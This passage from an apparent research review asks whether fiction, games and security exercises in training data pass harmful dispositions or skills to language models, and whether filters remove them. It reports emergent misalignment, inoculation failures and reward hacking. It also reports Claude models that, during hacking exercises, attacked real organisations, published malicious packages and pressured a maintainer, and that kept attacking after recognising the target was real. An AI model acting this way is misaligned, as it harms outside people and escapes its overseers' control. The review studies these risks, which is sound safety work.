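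Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a different explanation. They argue that bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, without any change of character. They measured the resemblance inside the original model, before any harmful training:

distance = 1 − cosine(activity on the new prompt, average activity on the training prompts)

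After the harmful training, more distant prompts produced less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern.

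Format mattered as well as subject. Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets without changing their content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code in which a function returns the advice. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

This may explain why the stories in *Story Imprinting* had such a strong effect. They consist mostly of one person asking another for advice, which is very close to what happens in a chat. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that a behaviour carries over when the model's internal state in a chat resembles its state at the same point in a story. A chapter in which a burglar works alone at night should be less like an ordinary chat. It may be closer to a task in which the model works alone on a computer and encounters a locked account, but none of these studies tested that.

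### Telling the model that the behaviour is harmless

A fictional frame is one way to signal that bad conduct isn't meant to be copied. Researchers have tried a more direct method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it. They leave the prompt out when people use the model, hoping that the behaviour will disappear too.

Inoculation prompting works on standard tests, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misaligned behaviour can come back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model gave acceptable answers to ordinary questions, but when a question mentioned an educational purpose, it showed misalignment well beyond insecure code. With other inoculation prompts, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the prompt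 could bring the behaviour back if it had a similar form.

Mixing in harmless data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when the model represents them more like the original training prompt. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about distance. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller, but still present, when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

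The closest parallel to a genre label is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where O'Brien, Young and colleagues invented a word for a special mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in that mode but behave normally outside it. Then they trained the model to give dangerous advice, with a prompt that placed it in the special mode. The table shows how often it misbehaved under prompts without the invented word.

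| Model and prompt | Dangerous advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Special documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents roughly halved the misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt, but a single related word brought most or all of it back. Standard inoculation prompting did as well or better on the main tests. Beyond 300 million tokens of documents, misbehaviour began to rise again, perhaps because the model was learning the examples of bad behaviour better than the condition attached to them. By analogy, a model that had learned a bad habit from fiction might behave well in ordinary use and show the habit when a user mentions a story or a game.

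It also matters where a model encounters an excuse for bad behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a test of its work instead of doing the work. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly. In their experiments, a short training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable prevented this broader misalignment. They then tried to get the same result by training a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

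The model came to praise reward hacking and defend it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link cheating to ethical views previously unconnected to it, the model adopted those views after learning to cheat. So a model that can explain why a villain's conduct belongs in a story may still generalise from that conduct in ways the explanation doesn't predict.

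### Willingness and know-how

Dangerous advice to a rude user may well be operational, but the stories did not supply its technical content. They never mentioned the situations in the test, so GPT-4.1 must already have learned what a circuit breaker does and how to bypass it, and the stories affected when it gave out that information.

The other experiments also provide evidence about dispositions, but they don't show that a story can teach a model to do something it couldn't already do. The blackmail test requires only a secret and an email account, and the prompt provides both. Tice and colleagues' questions state the harmful action as one of the options. Vetter and colleagues suggest that their machine-written examples may have attached an existing persona to the assistant without teaching the model anything new.

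A model that had read about locks only in burglary novels might therefore become more willing to open someone's locked door without learning how to do it. The more worrying case is a model that learns the willingness from fiction and already has the method from another source, as GPT-4.1 did with the breaker.

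## Skills learned in games and simulated exercises

Unlike the sabotage stories, a game might teach a model how to do something, because the player has to carry out the task and sees whether it worked. Games differ in how much of the real task they include. In one video game, a player opens a locked door by pressing a button, which teaches nothing about locks. Another game simulates the pins, and the player has to find the right height for each. A locksmith's apprentice may practise on a real lock screwed to a board, and anyone who can open that lock can open an identical one on a front door.

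Researchers have studied games at several points on this scale.

| Game or exercise | What it shares with a real task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe and simple poker | General ways of reasoning | The subject matter |
| Bluffing games | Persuading and lying | Serious consequences for the person deceived |
| Street scenes in a realistic video game | The objects to recognise, in nearly the same form | Some visual detail |
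| Computer security exercises | The software and the commands | A victim |

### Simple games and general reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a negotiation game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes whatever led to a good result more likely. Each model played against a copy of itself and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because some games favour one side, the researchers compared each result with the usual one:

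credit = result − average result for that side of that game

If the first player averages 0.6, a win earns 0.4 and a loss costs 1.6.

After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained by playing games that contained no test material, its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7 percent, and playing against random opponents did not help.

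To find out what had carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify certain habits in the model's written reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through possible cases one by one in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of mathematics solutions, presumably because most mathematics problems don't involve bets.

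Models that had been pretrained but not post-trained gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been through both, gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. The gains may therefore have come partly from games bringing out capabilities the models already had, rather than teaching new ones.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the games themselves mattered. They had a large model play games and write out its reasoning, then trained smaller models on the transcripts. For comparison, they trained other copies of the smaller models on the same amount of the large model's reasoning about ordinary problems in logic, mathematics and spatial tracking. The table shows average scores on 13 tests.

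| Model | Before training | The three *SPIRAL* games | 29 families of games | Ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 53.7% |

For the first three models, reasoning about games was about as useful as reasoning about anything else. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing from the three original games, and further self-play on them left its score at 42.9 percent. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on the moves, without the written reasoning, its score fell to 28.8 percent, well below its starting score. Most of the benefit seems to come from the written reasoning, which a model can reuse on other problems, rather than from knowing how to win.

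In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models learned little about the games they trained on, but their algebra scores still improved by 21.8 percent, so whatever carried over can't have been skill at the games. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training on the arcade game Snake and a rotation puzzle also improved answers to illustrated mathematics questions. Transfer isn't automatic, though, and *Stratagem* (2026) identifies reasoning that is too specific to one game as one of two main obstacles.

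Training on a wider variety of games helped, as variety did for image generators tested on held-out combinations. With the number of games played held fixed, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 percent after training on 4 families of games and 63.5 percent after training on 23. The new games improved the model's mathematics more than the three original games did, probably because many of the new ones require players to add up cards or goods.

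Training on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's logic scores by 28.5 points but its knowledge scores by only 6.7. Playing tic-tac-toe doesn't teach a model facts such as how many pins a lock has. But it might make the model better at working out a step that the novels left out, which is the worry about models filling gaps for themselves.

### Games that reward lying

In Werewolf, players with secret roles argue about which of them are the killers, and the killers have to lie to survive. A model that learns to lie well in the game could also use that skill to deceive a user.

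Liu and colleagues tested their trained models on Truth and Deception, a game that none of them had practised. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original model won 49.6 percent of games, the model trained on negotiation won 82.8 percent, and the model trained on tic-tac-toe won 79.9 percent. Tic-tac-toe offers no opportunity to lie, so most of the improvement probably came from better general reasoning rather than skill at deception. When the trained models played one another, the negotiation-trained model won 55.8 percent of its games, so negotiation may have added a little. Because Truth and Deception is itself a game, these results don't show whether the skills transfer outside games.

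Other studies measure deception inside a game. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) places a model at the decisive moment of a game based on Secret Hitler, when admitting its role will probably make it lose. The model gets no practice beforehand, so this tests whether it will lie rather than what it learns from lying. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) compares the language of models assigned different roles in Chinese-language Werewolf, but knowing a model's role isn't enough to tell whether a particular statement is a lie.

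There is some reason to expect dishonesty to spread. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), fine-tuning on a mixture with as little as 1 percent misaligned examples made models dishonest in other situations, but those examples were not games. The rules of Werewolf call for lying, so they might limit the spread as inoculation prompts do. They might also have the same weakness, which is that the lying returns whenever a conversation resembles the game.

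To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on Werewolf and another on an equally demanding game without deception, then give both an ordinary job and check whether they report their mistakes honestly. Without the second copy, researchers could mistake a general improvement in reasoning for skill at lying, as the tic-tac-toe result shows.

### Streets from a video game

A model can learn to recognise real things from a game that looks like the real world. Developers of self-driving cars need pictures in which every pixel has a label, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Labelling by hand took about an hour per picture for CamVid, a set of real street scenes. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) used 24,966 pictures from Grand Theft Auto V. They intercepted the game's instructions to the graphics hardware to identify which pixels showed the same surface,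 so a label applied in one picture carried over to others. Labelling the whole set took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per picture.

They then trained a network to label real streets. For each kind of object, the score compares the pixels the network got right with all the pixels involved:

score for "car" = pixels correctly labelled "car" ÷ pixels that show a car or that the network labelled "car"

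The table gives the average over 11 kinds of object.

| Real pictures in training | Game pictures in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 43.6% |
| All 367 | None | 65.0% |
| A quarter | All | 63.9% |
| A third | All | 65.2% |
| Half | All | 66.5% |
| All 367 | All | 68.9% |

When the network also trained on the game pictures, it needed only a third of the real ones to match its score from the full real set. With the game pictures alone, it scored more than 20 points lower, but adding about 90 real pictures closed nearly all of that gap. This suggests that a model that has learned a subject from a close imitation may need only a small number of real examples to do nearly as well as one trained on many.

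The benefit varied between objects. On KITTI, another set of real street images, adding the game pictures raised the score for pedestrians from 1.0 to 29.7 percent but lowered the score for cyclists from 27.9 to 22.6 percent.

Images from Grand Theft Auto V look much more like photographs than cartoons do, so this is an easy case of transfer between styles. As in the tests on drawings, even the network trained only on game images had probably been pretrained on photographs.

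The experiment is old, but later work is consistent with it. *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) also used game scenes, which reduced the number of real pictures and the amount of training that networks needed. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, still lists the Grand Theft Auto V pictures as a useful dataset and notes that newer methods perform well on them.

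### Security exercises and real systems

Computer security exercises involve almost the whole task of a real attack. In the usual kind, capture the flag, a player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The network runs the same sorts of software as real companies. An exercise differs from a crime in who owns the system and whether they agreed to the attack, but the software responds to a command the same way in both. Someone who has learned to break into the practice network therefore doesn't have to translate what they learned to attack a real one.

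Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during simulated hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a long analysis. The same outside company had built all the exercises. Each prompt gave the model a fictional scenario and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in these tests.

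In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third model, used only for internal research, decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from similar points.

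The incidents show that describing a task as a game or simulation doesn't stop a model's skills from working on real targets, since the prompts described a simulation and the attacks worked on real organisations. They don't show that exercises alone can teach a model to break into real systems, because these models had also read real security material, and the fictional frame was in the prompts, not the training data.

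### Telling the model that the target is real

Anthropic first said that the models in these incidents attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the targets were simulated. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, without the rest of the exercise, it judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent.

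The researchers also reran parts of the incident with edited evidence. When they added stronger signs that the situation was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

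When told plainly that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always stopped pursuing its original route, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident after deliberately giving the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world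 harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said at first that they did not know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to indicate, in up to 16 ways, that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. It stopped in most runs only when the summary also contained a section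 telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

Anthropic's flat statement worked and AISI's edits did not, perhaps because of where the model read them. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. This explanation would fit the finding about reminders, but the two incidents also differed in other ways.

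Either way, the replays are evidence against the source answer, according to which a model that can tell an exercise from reality will keep the two separate. Mythos 5 could often tell the difference when asked, but it carried on anyway.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises to measure how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or less.

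These figures are hard to interpret because they come from a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. Anthropic's own reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident was less reassuring. Two of the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

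## Whether fiction holds enough detail to act on

In the security exercises, Claude worked on real software and could see immediately whether a command had succeeded. A model that has read about locks only in novels has no lock to test its ideas on. Any method it gives a user has to come from the novels or its own reasoning, so it matters how much of the method novelists write down.

### What a usable procedure contains

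Someone following a procedure needs the right components and quantities, the order of the steps, the conditions the steps require, a way to correct mistakes, and usually some practised skill. Novelists have reasons to include some of these and leave out others.

| What the person needs | For the lock | What a novel tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The right tools for that type of lock | A named tool, sometimes the wrong one |
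| Quantities | How much force to use | A word such as "gently" |
| Order | What to do first and what to do next | The main steps, shortened |
| Conditions | Which locks the method works on | Whatever lock the plot requires |
| Correction of errors | How to notice a stuck pin and free it | The failure, but seldom the remedy |
| Practised skill | Fingers that can feel a pin move | A remark that the burglar has it |

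Nobody seems to have counted these across many novels, so the last column is a guess based on what novelists are trying to do. A burglary scene needs a tool and a sense of progress, but it rarely needs a measurement. Mistakes also survive longer in fiction. If a repair manual gives the wrong screw size, readers complain and the publisher can correct the next edition. A thriller can sell just as well if its burglar picks a lock with a hairpin that wouldn't work in reality.

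Novels may describe more failures than manuals do, because a burglary without problems is dull to read about. But when a lock pin sticks in a novel, the story usually turns to the risk of being caught and never explains how to free the pin. No text can teach all of the skill required, so manuals have only a small advantage over novels in that respect.

### The investigation of "Deadline"

Some fiction is much more technical. Many readers of American science fiction magazines in the 1940s liked the pages of technical explanation best, according to *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017). One of these magazines, *Astounding Science-Fiction*, published Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" in its March 1944 issue. The story is about an agent sent to destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. The United States was secretly building such a bomb in the Manhattan Project, and counterintelligence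 officers wanted to know where Cartmill had got his information.

Most of the technical detail in Cartmill's story came from his editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at MIT and followed what scientists and journalists published about atomic energy. In August 1943, Campbell wrote to Cartmill that researchers had separated uranium-235, a form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, in quantities "measured in pounds". He answered several more letters with further explanations. Cartmill had the agent in his story recite the explanations almost word for word, although the plot needs very little of them.

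An officer questioned Campbell on March 8. Other agents checked Cartmill's mail and had his postman ask him about the story. Cartmill at first insisted that nobody had given him any scientific facts, then showed an agent Campbell's letters. Investigators also interviewed two of Campbell's acquaintances. Edgar Norton, an engineer at Bell Labs, called the story "utterly fantastic", and the writer Will Jenkins called it "quite accurate", but both said everything in it was already public.

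"Deadline" seems to have contained little or nothing beyond published science. Campbell may have had private help, since he told the writer Robert Heinlein in January 1940 that he had spent half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia University. But that was more than three years before the government asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy.

"Deadline" would not have helped someone build a bomb much, because it gives only part of the principle and a faulty outline, well short of instructions. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Death dust, 1941* that the story correctly says that separated uranium-235 can make a bomb, as many others did, but has little truth in its specifics. He finds a similar mixture in an article that Campbell published in 1941. Campbell knew that separating uranium would matter, but he did not seem to understand how a reactor or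 a fission bomb would work.

A builder also needed enormous factories. Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project took the labour of about 1 percent of American civilian workers. Lobner notes, in an article also called *Deadline*, that the project's first large production reactor started in September 1944, six months after the story appeared. A rival government that read *Astounding* would still have had almost all of this work to do.

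Officials had other reasons to worry. W. B. Parsons, a security officer at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consulted technical experts and accepted that the facts might be public. But he objected to someone gathering them in one convenient place and openly discussing steps that the project was taking in secret. Lobner also mentions a concern that such stories could help people working on one part of a secret project understand the rest. On that view, "Deadline" was most useful to readers who already knew much of what it described.

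Wartime officials also disagreed about whether it mattered that the source was fiction. In Dana Chambers's thriller *The Last Secret*, a physicist describes a uranium bomb in nearly the same words as a 1941 newspaper report. Jake Lockhart of the Office of Censorship warned the publisher that a novel containing facts about secret matters could inform the enemy just as well as a newspaper could. But in 1945, an army officer thought many people would take an atom smasher less seriously because it had appeared in a Superman comic strip.

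### Ten details and ten novels

Parsons's objection to gathering facts in one place applies more strongly to language models. A wartime reader would have had to find the right magazines and newspapers, but a model learns from all the novels in its training data together.

Suppose a procedure has ten essential details, and each novel on the subject has a 0.3 probability of containing any particular one. The probability that a single novel contains all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. With ten novels, the probability that at least one of them contains a particular detail is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the omissions are independent, so that one omission doesn't make any other more likely, the probability that the ten novels together contain everything is:

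(1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

If every novelist instead omits the same detail, perhaps because it is boring, the probability is zero, however many novels the model is trained on. In an intermediate case, nine details are as common as before and the tenth appears in only 1 percent of novels.

| Number of novels | All omissions independent | One detail in 1% of novels | One detail in no novel |
|---|---|---|---|
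| 5 | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 75% | 7% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 0% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0% |

Two people can agree about how vague a typical novel is and still disagree about whether novels are safe to leave in the training data, because they expect different patterns in what novelists leave out. A large enough library would fill every gap if novelists left out different details, but not if they all left out the same ones.

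Different novels may leave out the same details, partly because novelists write for similar readers, hardly any of whom want to know how much force to apply to a lock. Novelists also copy from one another and from the same sources, as Chambers did from the newspaper. Ten novels that take their technical passages from one article contain no more technical detail than that article does. But different plots call for different details. A heist novel may list the tools, and a comedy may dwell on the burglar's mistakes. Shared omissions are probably more common for quantities and conditions than for tools or the main steps.

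The calculation also assumes that every detail is correct. If the novels contradict one another and the model picks the right version of each detail 90 percent of the time, the probability of getting all ten right falls from 75 percent to about 26 percent.

The reconstruction objection applies to shared omissions, which protect less the easier it is for the model to find the missing detail elsewhere, such as in a physics textbook, or to infer it. In the example with one detail missing from every novel, there is a 77 percent chance that the ten novels together contain the other nine details. If the model could work out the tenth half the time, it would have the whole procedure about 39 percent of the time.

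### Combining facts from different documents

Having all ten details in the training data is only useful if the model can combine them. *Connecting the Dots* tested this with several puzzles besides the relabelled cities and the arithmetic rules.

| What the model had to work out | What it saw in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How biased a coin was | The results of individual flips | The answers showed whether a model had seen a 70% or an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4 |
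| Hidden values, each 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several values were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |
| Which two unnamed rules produced some numbers | Inputs and outputs, without saying which rule applied | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| The result of combining rules it had learned | Inputs and outputs for each rule, and examples of combining other rules | 6 points above the baseline for applying one rule after another, 20 points for adding or subtracting them |

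The coin task shows that a model can learn from many documents that each contain almost no useful evidence. Telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. Similarly, hundreds of burglars' remarks in novels might reveal quite a lot about a lock, even if each remark reveals almost nothing.

The models did much worse at combining rules, which is closer to assembling a procedure. They also did poorly when the rules had no names. This could matter for fiction, because one novelist may call a lock's pins "pins" while another mentions only something small that gives way inside the lock.

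*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies the earlier experiments as induction, because the model has to find a pattern common to many observations. Joining separate facts is a different task. Researchers usually test it with two-hop questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" To answer, a model has to recall who directed the film and then when he was born.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built such questions from up to six real facts and tested open models on them, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The models had to answer without writing their reasoning. When testing a model's memory, the researchers used a question only if the model could recall every fact it required. Even so, these three models combined two remembered facts only 37 to 64 percent of the time, and four or more at most 12 percent of the time.

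The models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen irrelevant chains of facts. All three models then combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94 percent of the time. Longer chains were still difficult, and the best model, Kimi, combined six facts only 29 percent of the time.

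The training data may have to show facts being combined before a model can combine them in this way. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people, such as when someone was born and who their closest friend was. Only some of these people also appeared in passages that combined such facts. The models recalled single facts with 97 percent accuracy but still failed to combine them. Adding combined passages to pretraining, in nine different formats, helped the models answer new questions about the people in those passages, but never about the others.

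Zhang and Chen (2026) found a similar limit in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking fact had never been part of a two-hop example in training. They built a modified version that processes the question twice and passes the linking item from the first round to the second. Two of its three variants answered these questions almost perfectly, but only when they were trained to predict only the answer. When Zhang and Chen trained the modified design to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined.

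Larger models and more training data help somewhat. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 percent on a very simple two-hop question about birth years, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn this kind of reasoning but need a lot of training data. A model can also fail despite having the knowledge, because it may correctly retrieve the linking item and then fail to use it in its later layers, according to earlier research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

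All of these results concern answers given without written reasoning, but current models routinely reason in writing. The results are therefore less reassuring than they might look for a lock that appears only in novels, even though few novelists bring together details from one another's books. Once a model has written down a fact, that fact is part of the text it is working from, and Detkov and colleagues showed that this makes it much easier to combine with others. A model could first list everything it remembers about locks and then arrange the list.

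Recalling a procedure also differs somewhat from following a chain of facts, because a model can recall one detail without knowing another. It must identify a film's director before it can find the director's birth year, but it can recall which tool a fictional burglar used without knowing how hard he pressed. It mainly needs to know which questions to ask, and it could learn that from manuals on other subjects, such as bicycles.

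The same manuals could make the result misleading. A model that has learned from them that a manual page includes a figure for force may supply one even if no novel contained it. The page would then look complete, and a beginner could not easily tell which figure the model had invented.

### From correct text to a finished task

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from AI models improved beginners' laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked on five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

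The researchers told participants what to achieve but gave them no written procedure. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean much.

The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one step. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible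 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models helped most with the order of the steps. Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but more with molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not notice a wrong suggestion, whereas an expert can spot it and ask a better question.

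Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that video may be better than text for showing how to keep equipment sterile or what healthy cells look like. A novel is even less suited to this, because its author usually describes how the work feels to a character, and readers can't check their technique against that.

But a lack of practised skill was not always the main obstacle. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for people without a teacher. For some tasks, time, materials and repeated attempts may make up for much of the missing instruction.

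So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete them. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the trial's success rates are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with current ones. The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working alone would have to find or build.

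These models had presumably trained on many real laboratory manuals and textbooks. A model that knew the subject only from fiction would have less information and probably make more mistakes about materials and quantities. If the finding about cloning applies more widely, those mistakes would cause serious problems even if the model got all the steps in the right order.

A written description should be easier to turn into a result when the whole task takes place on a computer, because the model can carry out the steps itself, read the error messages and try again, as Claude did in the security exercises. A novel that supplied only an outline might then be enough, since the model could find the missing quantities and conditions by experiment.

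## Text filters: what they remove and what fiction leaves behind

A novel can teach a model about locks only if it stays in the training data. Safety filters usually screen for a subject, such as dangerous biology, regardless of whether a document is a manual or a story. A filter might therefore remove a burglary novel along with the manuals or keep it, depending on the novel's vocabulary and the filter's design.

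Developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check what their filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their harm filters only in general terms. Some older filters may have favoured fiction. For GPT-3, OpenAI removed web pages that looked too different from a reference set, which included BookCorpus, a collection made up largely of novels. Some current filters mainly target material other than harmful knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

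### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

O'Brien and colleagues documented their filter for *Deep Ignorance* much more fully. They started with scientific papers that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its appearances in their labelled papers were in the risky ones. This left 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

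A program then counted these terms in every training document and flagged any document with two or more of them. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document. The weak version did the same for most of the training data, but for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science and more questions and answers, it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier judged risky.

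The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested each model's knowledge of biology by giving it four answers to choose from and, separately, by measuring the probability it assigned to each answer on its own. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

| Filter | Main training documents removed | Late-stage documents removed | Biology, four options shown | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
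|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models still scored well above chance when they could see the answer options. The researchers had dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading the question, but the remaining questions may still contain some clues. The filtered models may also have learned a little biology from documents that the filter missed.

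To test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the risky papers. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still did worse on the biology questions than the unfiltered one. A post-training safeguard failed much sooner, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it.

The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good text, since the papers and test questions the researchers borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that slower relearning may reflect how a model's weights happen to be arranged as well as what the filter removed.

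Filtering gave little protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Keeping a thriller out of the training data would therefore do little to stop a model from helping a user who pastes in a page of it. The user already has the page, but the model could still help interpret it or fill in what it leaves out.

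### Would the filter catch a novel?

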